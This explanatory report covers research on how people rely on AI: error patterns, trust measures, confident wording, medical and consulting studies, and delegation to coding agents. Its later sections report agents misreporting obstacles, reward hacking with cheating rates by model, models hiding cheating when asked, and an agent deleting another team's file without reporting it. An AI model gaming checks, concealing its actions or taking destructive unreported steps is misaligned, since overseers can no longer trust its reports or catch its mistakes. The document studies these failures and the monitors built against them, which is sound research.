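A more recent experiment did not find the expected reaction to mistakes on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults each watched an AI tool attempt to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, which were on the simplest diagrams for half of the participants and on the most complex for the other half.

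Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules encouraged participants to bid what the chance was worth to them. The average bid fell as the number of errors rose, from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

Bids differed little depending on whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams. They averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. A small effect is still possible, because the margin of error allows for a difference of up to about 3 cents, half the drop in bids between one error and five.

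To explain the result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between alignment and clarity. A tool's pattern of successes and failures is aligned if it matches what users already expect, and clear if users can tell what the pattern is. An aligned pattern quickly becomes clear, because a few examples confirm what people already assumed. But a pattern can be clear without resembling human ability, as with a calculator.

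Errors on only the simplest diagrams are strange, but participants could notice that pattern about as easily as a pattern of errors on only the most complex ones. Someone who noticed it could sensibly bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, so their average bid would stay about the same. On this account, people don't mind a tool that makes strange errors if they can see the pattern in them.

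The researchers propose testing this with errors that are hard to predict, for example by linking them to unusual characters in the diagram's labels or scattering them at random. They expect unclear patterns to deter people more than strange ones. If they are right, people would be more willing to use the patchy model from the earlier example than the erratic one, as long as they could see what the patchy model's ten failures had in common.

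Several differences between the experiments could explain why Dreyfuss and Raux found an effect and Anthis and colleagues mostly didn't. The most obvious is the gap in difficulty between the easy and hard tasks. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, nearly everyone could solve the easy math problems and about four in five people failed the hard ones. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, the diagrams in the demonstration had three to seven boxes, and most adults could draw any of them, given time. Under the ability model, a smaller gap should produce a smaller reaction.

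The experiments also differed in how much evidence participants saw. In the math experiment, they saw a single result, so they had to interpret it using their existing beliefs about difficulty. In the diagram experiment, they saw ten results and then a summary with the percentage of errors. Someone who knows that a tool fails three times in ten has less need to interpret each failure.

Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI significantly more than errors on hard ones did, as the math experiment would predict. But those lower expectations didn't lead to clearly lower bids.

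Finally, some people may have got used to jagged models. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five errors on easy diagrams led to significantly lower bids than five errors on hard ones. Among the others, the difference was not significant. But Anthis and colleagues found this by exploring the data afterwards, and people who follow news about AI don't necessarily use it much. The gap in difficulty and the error summary seem more likely explanations, and an experiment could test both by showing people ten results on the math problems instead of one.

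### Whether people learn to guess better

None of these experiments focused on people who use current models for their daily work, so it isn't clear how much experience helps. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied learning over a short period. Its 240 participants used one simulated assistant for three unrelated jobs, with ten rounds of each. The assistant was right 30% of the time when spotting grammar errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. After every round, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

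People carried their impressions from one job to the next. If someone's estimate at the end of one job was ten points higher, their first estimate for the next job was about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any such carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict because real models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. But in this experiment, the carry-over meant that someone who had just seen the assistant answer questions about pictures would expect too much of its grammar.

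Participants also changed their minds only about half as fast as they should have under Bayes' rule. Suppose someone expects the assistant to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. The assistant then gets three of the next ten right. Under Bayes' rule, the estimate should fall to 55%, but at half speed it would fall only to about 68%.

Participants who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire began with slightly more optimistic estimates. People's beliefs about the assistant strongly predicted whether they let it answer for them.

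Teaching people about a model's specific weaknesses has had more success. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to decide whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The researchers then taught the participants descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and had them decide again on the same questions. Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting when the model would fail. Those with graduate training in computer science improved less.

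An earlier study taught people the same descriptions and found no benefit, but it measured how many questions people got right with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can correctly decide not to trust a model and still not know the answer.

The improvement was uneven. These are some of the changes in how often participants correctly anticipated the model's failures:

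| Subject | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't really fit them. The study was small, drew participants from the researchers' own network, and had no comparison group that saw the questions twice without teaching. Descriptions of GPT-3.5's weaknesses would also be of little use with a current model.

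Some people test a model themselves. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some users tried out an AI partner on moves that seemed obvious, to help them decide how far to rely on it later. By the ability model, this is a good way to catch an incompetent partner, but a pass is weak evidence of strength, even for a person. In the table of colleagues, it raised the chance of being strong only from 50% to 55%. For a jagged model, a pass on obvious moves is even weaker evidence about other kinds of moves. A better test is a sample of the work the user plans to hand over, at a point where a mistake would do little harm.

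## Relying on a model more than its reliability warrants

Trying a model on a sample of real work helps a user decide which tasks to give it, but the user still has to decide whether to act on each answer. In 2023, lawyers in New York filed a court brief that cited six cases a language model had invented, although they had the training to look the cases up. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use such incidents in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* to argue that skilled professionals also accept errors that sound plausible, especially when they lack time to check.

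### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

People who trust a model are willing to depend on it because they expect it to do well. They often rely on it too, meaning they act on what it produces. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on AI to save time or effort. An office worker who doubts a model's summary may send it anyway because the meeting starts in five minutes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites research in which people accepted an AI's advice despite reservations about the system. Surveys of how much people trust AI are therefore weak evidence of what they do with its answers.

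To measure reliance, researchers compare what the user did with whether the model was right:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Each row gives a rate:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected / all right answers

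The share of all answers that a user accepts says little about either rate. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and three users each accept 80:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| User who picks at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% |
| User who prefers impressive errors | 60 | 20 | 100% | 25% |

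All three have an acceptance rate of 80%, the same as the model's accuracy. A user can accept nearly every answer and still rely on the model too little. If 99 of the 100 answers were right, a user who accepted 95 would reject at least four correct ones.

A high over-reliance rate isn't always a sign of bad judgement. If a model is right 99% of the time and the user has no way to check it, the user does best to accept every answer, including all the wrong ones, which makes the over-reliance rate 100%. The rate is worrying when the user could have spotted the errors, or when the errors do enough harm that the user should have done the task another way.

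Acceptance also doesn't show whether the model influenced anyone, since the user may have had the same answer in mind already. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes this criticism of studies that only count how often people agree with an AI. A common solution is to have people answer first, show them the AI's advice and let them change their minds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the two scores that researchers calculate from the cases where one side is right and the other wrong:

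relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases where the user began wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / all cases where the user began right and the advice was wrong

Suppose someone starts with the wrong answer on 20 questions where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer on 15 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 75%. If they start with the right answer on 10 questions where the AI is wrong, and keep it on 4 but give it up on 6, their relative self-reliance is 40%.

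This method suits questions with one short answer. Chatbot users rarely write down their own answer first, and a long reply can be partly right. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead planted errors in a chatbot's replies and counted how many remained in participants' finished work. The 77 participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. While planning the trip, people who kept more of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer pasted one to three times, and sometimes edited the text afterwards.

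The experiment can't show how common over-reliance is, because Liu and colleagues set time limits that made the chatbot's help necessary and instructed the chatbot to defend its errors when participants questioned them. The researchers found the copying pattern by sorting through many possible patterns of behaviour, so it needs to be confirmed with new participants.

### What makes an answer look right

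People who can't check an answer tend to judge it by how it reads. This works fairly well when the answer comes from a person, because someone who explains a tax rule fluently and in detail usually knows it. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users may therefore mistake a polished style for reliability.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from the text alone. In the study, 122 American adults each read 40 questions, with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

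People in the study generally overestimated the models. With GPT-3.5, their estimates differed from the actual success rate by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no more accurate. But the study used questions chosen from across the full range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Someone who knew how well a model does on ordinary questions would have overestimated it here too.

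The choice of questions is less of a problem for the discrimination results. The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75 to 78% of the time, while people's confidence was higher for the right one only 59 to 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to people.

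In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in answers that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am not sure". They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence.

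Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence improved people's calibration and their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses whose wording already matched, so they didn't test a chatbot that worked this way. Participants' own answers became no more accurate, because people who recognised a doubtful answer usually didn't know a better one. A warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask a colleague.

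It is less clear why models sound surer than they are. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this may happen because companies train models on people's preferences between answers, and people prefer long, detailed ones. They also suggest that once a model has written an answer, it may produce whatever explanation best fits that answer.

### Confident wording in different languages

A phrase such as "I think" signals doubt in some languages and is only polite in others. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how this difference affects people's reliance on language models. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models thousands of MMLU questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted the models to express certainty or doubt in their answers. Speakers of each language rated the strength of GPT-4o's wording,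 and classifiers trained on those ratings scored the Llama models' wording.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The researchers combined the two sets of results into one measure:

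over-reliance risk = share of confidently worded answers that are wrong × share of confidently worded answers that people rely on

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Reliance on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Over-reliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
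| Over-reliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but this did not necessarily make Japanese users safer. Bilingual people who saw replies in both languages relied more on the hedged ones in Japanese, apparently because they took the hedges less seriously.

The risk figures depend on some strong assumptions. Multiplying the two rates assumes that people rely on wrong confident answers as often as on right ones, and participants never saw an answer that might have looked suspicious. The figures also cover only confidently worded answers. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and at most 41% of its Japanese ones. As a share of all answers, confident errors that people would rely on therefore come to about 3% in English, 5% in German and at most 5% in Japanese, so Japanese no longer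 stands out. (This leaves out hedged errors, which people also relied on more in Japanese.)

The measure also ignores under-reliance. Someone who never used the model would have an over-reliance risk of zero, but would have to look up thousands of answers that GPT-4o had right. GPT-4o's confident answers were somewhat more accurate than its hedged ones. For the Llama models, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, so users had no good reason to rely more on a confident answer. Models rarely state their certainty unless someone asks, and people relied on answers without such a statement even more than on emphatic ones.

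### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), the source of the term "jagged technological frontier", shows how over-reliance on a model can harm professional work. The final version was published in March 2026, but the experiment used GPT-4 as of April 2023. Of the 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants who took part, some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 along with videos and documents on how to use it well.

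About half of the consultants worked on developing a new shoe through 18 smaller tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the tasks, worked 25% faster and scored 30 to 34% higher on quality than those without it.

The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would give the wrong answer if someone simply pasted in the material.

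| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Time spent, in minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Wrong recommendations were nearly twice as common among people who used GPT-4 as among those who didn't, and more than two and a half times as common among those who used GPT-4 and also received the guidance. The guidance may have made people too confident in the model, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups is only weakly significant.

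Graders who did not know the right answer scored the consultants' reasoning for coherence, judging only how clear and persuasive it was. Among consultants who gave the wrong recommendation, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. A manager who judged these reports by how well they read would have found the AI-assisted errors harder to catch.

The gains in quality on the shoe tasks look real, but the same polish may account for part of their size. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues had design experts grade the work again, the gains were slightly larger. They shrank to between 12 and 14% when experts judged only the creativity of individual shoe ideas.

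The researchers chose the brand case, a single task, because GPT-4 failed it, so the experiment doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks, and newer models might well solve it. Each consultant did only one of the two kinds of work, so the results also can't show that success with shoes would make someone trust the model on brands, as human projection would predict. But skilled people, with their bonuses partly at stake, did worse with a model's help on a task that most of them could do alone.

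### Good medical advice that didn't reach the user

The losses in the brand case came from a model that was wrong, but a user can also do badly with a model that would have been right. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK, run between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each consulted a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

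When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition more often.

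The transcripts show where the relevant conditions got lost:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

When given the full facts, the models missed only about five cases in 100. About 26 more were missed because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and at least 34 more because the participant didn't list the one the model had mentioned.

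Much of this came from poor communication between participants and the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out necessary information. Only seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. Doctors ask questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

Some failures clearly came from the model. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. This is a potentially fatal case of the failure of invariance described earlier. In two other conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details.

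Participants who ignored a correct suggestion were under-relying on the model, but they had little basis for telling which suggestions were correct. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 39% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

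The comparison on conditions probably exaggerates the gap between models and users. An answer got full credit for naming any one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.3 on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone chose exactly one. On that measure, the models' own errors took about 44 points off a perfect score, and having a person use the model took off at least 12 more. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant.

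All three models are now old, and the participants were acting out symptoms they didn't have. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it's unclear whether people using them would do better. Follow-up questions from the model about the missing symptoms might close much of the gap, even if its medical knowledge were no better.

### Do users look at benchmark scores?

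Bean and colleagues also tested whether a benchmark would have predicted their results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with its users' results in each scenario. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. With about 24 exam questions and 60 user responses per scenario, the samples were too small to detect a modest relationship, but chance can't explain gaps of 60 percentage points.

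Tests with simulated patients didn't predict the results well either. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. It also did well on different scenarios than people did. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would probably have overestimated how well it would work with real people.

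Of these studies, only the medical one compares benchmark scores with what users achieve. The consultants' losses came from the model's uneven performance, and the experiments on wording use benchmark questions but concern how individual answers look. None of the studies showed people a benchmark score and measured whether they then relied on the model more, so they don't establish that ordinary users read benchmark scores.

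Scores could still affect users indirectly, for example when an employer picks a model because of them. Liu and colleagues cite research that treats a model's perceived competence as one influence on how much people rely on it. Researchers could next test whether scores affect reliance by telling some users that a model scored 95% on a benchmark, giving others no score, and comparing how many wrong answers each group accepts.

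### When people should rely on models more

People also reject good advice. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it is more accurate than the alternative. Relying less on a model after it fails is reasonable, and becomes aversion only when the user switches to something worse. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, people may also under-rely on machines because they overestimate their own abilities or can't see how the system works. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* adds that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks.

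Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than either group. In another study, doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone again did best. In both studies, the doctors would have scored higher by deferring to the AI more often.

A simple calculation shows when overriding a model helps. Suppose each question has one right answer and the model is right with probability *m*. The user rejects a fraction *u* of its right answers and accepts a fraction *o* of its wrong ones. After rejecting a wrong answer, the user finds the right one with probability *h*. The final accuracy is:

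accuracy = m × (1 − u) + (1 − m) × (1 − o) × h

Suppose a user rejects 5% of a model's right answers, replacing them with wrong ones, and rejects half of its wrong answers, correcting half of those. If the model is right 60% of the time, the user raises accuracy to 67%. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same user lowers accuracy to 91.5%, because the right answers they reject now outnumber the errors they correct. The user lowers accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 83% of the time.

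The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study overestimated the model, which was right only about half the time, but they would have done slightly better by following it more often. They went along with its answer on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on its answers.

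The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If one wrong answer in a hundred could kill a patient, catching it may be worth replacing several right answers with wrong ones that do no harm. The calculation also assumes that the user replaces a rejected answer with their own best guess. The New York lawyers had a much better option, since they could have looked up each citation to see whether the case existed, with almost no risk of rejecting a real one.

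## Letting agents act without checking each step

The New York lawyers who cited invented cases filed the brief themselves, so they had a chance to look the cases up first. An agent with access to the court's filing system could have submitted the brief before anyone read it.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means handing a task or decision to a model, with more or less checking. A shop that uses a model to handle refunds could delegate to four different degrees:

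| Degree | What happens with a refund | When someone can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The model recommends a refund and an employee pays it | Before the payment |
| Action with approval | The agent prepares the payment and an employee approves it | Before the payment |
| Action with later review | The agent pays, and an employee goes through the day's refunds in the evening | Hours after the payment |
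| Action without review | The agent pays and nobody looks | When a customer or accountant happens to notice |

An employee makes the final decision both when an agent only gives advice and when it needs approval to act, but approval takes only a click, so it is easier to give without thinking. The same agent can also have different degrees of autonomy for different actions. A programmer might let it read files freely but require approval before it deletes any.

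A wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it. When an agent acts on its own answer, it may do harm before anyone sees the mistake, and a later review helps only if someone can undo the action. For example, a company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back an email sent to a customer.

Most actions by agents seem easy to undo. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude judged which actions were irreversible. The sample counts single actions, so long programming jobs with many file edits weigh heavily in it. Even at 0.8%, an agent that takes 250 actions on a job would take two irreversible ones on average.

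Users report serious damage, as in the Replit deletion. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and rated 121 as irreversible or critical, though it rated most of the 3,607 as negligible or minor. People rarely post about sessions that went well, so these figures don't measure how often such damage happens.

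### When a check is worth its cost

Checking every action would remove much of the benefit of having an agent. Whether a particular check pays depends on what it is expected to save:

value of a check = failure rate × share of failures caught × loss from a failure

Suppose an agent fails on 2% of its tasks, a check catches 80% of the failures, and each failure costs $500. Checking a task is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8, so it saves money if it takes less than $8 of an employee's time. If the agent fails on 20% of its tasks, the same check is worth $80.

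It is a mistake to put an average failure rate into this formula when the agent does several kinds of work. For the emails, spreadsheets and scanned forms in the earlier example, with the same $500 loss and 80% catch rate, a check is worth:

| Task | Failure rate | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 2% | $8 |
| Spreadsheets | 5% | $20 |
| Scanned forms | 20% | $80 |
| Average of the three | 9% | $36 |

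If a check costs $25, an office that goes by the average loss per task, $36, will check everything. On 100 tasks of each kind, it will spend $7,500 to prevent $10,800 of losses, a net gain of $3,300. Checking only the forms would cost $2,500 and prevent $8,000 of losses, a net gain of $5,500. If a check costs $40, which is more than the average loss, the office will check nothing and miss a net gain of $4,000 from checking the forms.

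The loss also varies between tasks. If a bad email to an important client costs $5,000 instead of $500, checking that email is worth $80, as much as checking a form. If the review happens after the agent acts, the formula should count only losses that can still be recovered. Reviewing sent emails may not recover any of those losses, but it can reveal a problem before the agent sends more.

### Why people miss rare failures

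The formula treats the share of failures caught as fixed, but that share tends to fall when failures are rare. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and has gained nothing so far by reading closely.

Psychologists studied this problem in automated systems long before language models. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that people overlook more of a machine's failures when they have to attend to other tasks at the same time. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't prevent it.

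A more reliable agent can lead to more uncaught failures if its user checks its work less carefully. Suppose the agent's failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, but the user now catches 40% of failures instead of 80%. The share of tasks with an uncaught failure then rises from 0.4% to 0.6%.

Coding agents have produced some of the first large-scale evidence of this problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

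Like other acceptance rates, the 97% is weak evidence of whether users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so comparing the two rates isn't a reliable way to measure how closely they pay attention.

In an experiment from the same report, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

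Declining vigilance could explain that drop, but testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so most of the failures had another cause. Testers may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve", or may not have recognised the danger. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results also come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

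The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so people with real projects at stake might do better. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them. If the true figure were near 13.6%, the $8 check in the first example would be worth only about $1.36.

Anthropic used the experiment to support a change to its own product. In auto mode, a classifier (an automated filter) checks each action so the user doesn't have to, and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those it let through, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

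Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The report doesn't include the number of safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

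### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

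Anthropic offers a benign explanation, that people stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because a user who approves every action can correct Claude at the next approval request and rarely needs to interrupt, while a user who has turned those requests off can correct it only by interrupting.

For the same reason, though, a higher interruption rate doesn't mean that people intervene more overall. They may have replaced many rejections with a few interruptions. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasises that experienced users don't step in much more often, even though they give Claude much more freedom.

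Many interruptions aren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something in 32%. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to correct or inform Claude in only about 3% of turns. The study doesn't measure how many mistakes Claude made, so we can't tell from it whether that is often enough.

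Watching also catches some mistakes more easily than others. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it. The best way to test the benign explanation would be to repeat the experiment with experienced users who approve actions automatically, include harmless copies of dangerous commands, and count how many they stop in time.

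Among agents that customers built on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step is less practical on a long job. But if agents fail more often on complex tasks, then by the checking formula more checks are worthwhile there, unless the checks take much more effort or catch a much smaller share of failures.

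These data were collected when Claude Code users had to turn on automatic approval themselves. By June, a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, so a new user's agent now starts with freedom that earlier users granted gradually.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

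People who don't watch an agent work often rely on its final message. If the agent misunderstood the task, that message may accurately describe what it did without revealing the mistake. For example, an agent that books a flight for the wrong Tuesday will report that it booked the flight.

Agents can also leave problems they ran into out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes two tests in which the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions with extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent. A manager who reads a sales summary cannot tell that the March figures are missing if neither the summary nor the agent's report mentions it.

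*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers complained that the same models, despite impressive benchmark results, stopped before the job was done. OpenAI believes some of these testers missed last-minute improvements.

Agents also sometimes cheat by passing an automatic check without doing the work properly, which is called reward hacking. The security startup Gray Swan measures how often this happens across 25 scenarios. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the models tested, even though it had become worse at mentioning obstacles.

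Like a headline score, these averages don't show whether a model always cheats in a few scenarios or occasionally cheats in all of them.

In one run Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent had freed the space, so to catch the problem someone would also have had to check what else had changed.

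Asking an agent whether it cheated may not reveal that it did. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not disclose it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

The full record of an agent's actions is better evidence than its summary, but finding a problem in it takes a lot of work. HackBench, a test from Meta, consists of 169 records of AI research agents that cheated. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the records average 264 commands each and that typically only one command is the cheat. At ten seconds per command, a person would need 44 minutes to read an average record.

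Language models could do this reading, but they aren't yet dependable at it. The best model on HackBench, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 at identifying the exact commands used to cheat. A model would get that score if it found 65% of the cheating commands and 65% of the commands it flagged were cheating. Meta's team inserted the cheating into 128 of the records, so models may perform differently on cheating that agents come up with themselves.

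### Agents that rely on other agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents, so they also have to decide when to trust a partner and when to check. Chu and Huang tested seven models on this in October (*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, 2026). In each of 324 scenarios, a model made three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner's work, help the partner or pay for a backup. The instructions gave the partner's chances of success and the cost of each action, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice every time.

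GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios, and the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. Their most common mistake with checks was buying too many. In 32 scenarios where testing a partner cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 could not have led to a better decision.

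In one scenario, which works much like the checking formula, a team can pay 0.30 units to test a junior colleague's work, but the test reduces the expected loss by only 0.046. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought the test, which raised the expected total cost slightly, from 10.01 to 10.26.

Some models also skipped tests that were worth running. Across 42 scenarios with such a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped it in eight and Qwen3.8 27B in five.

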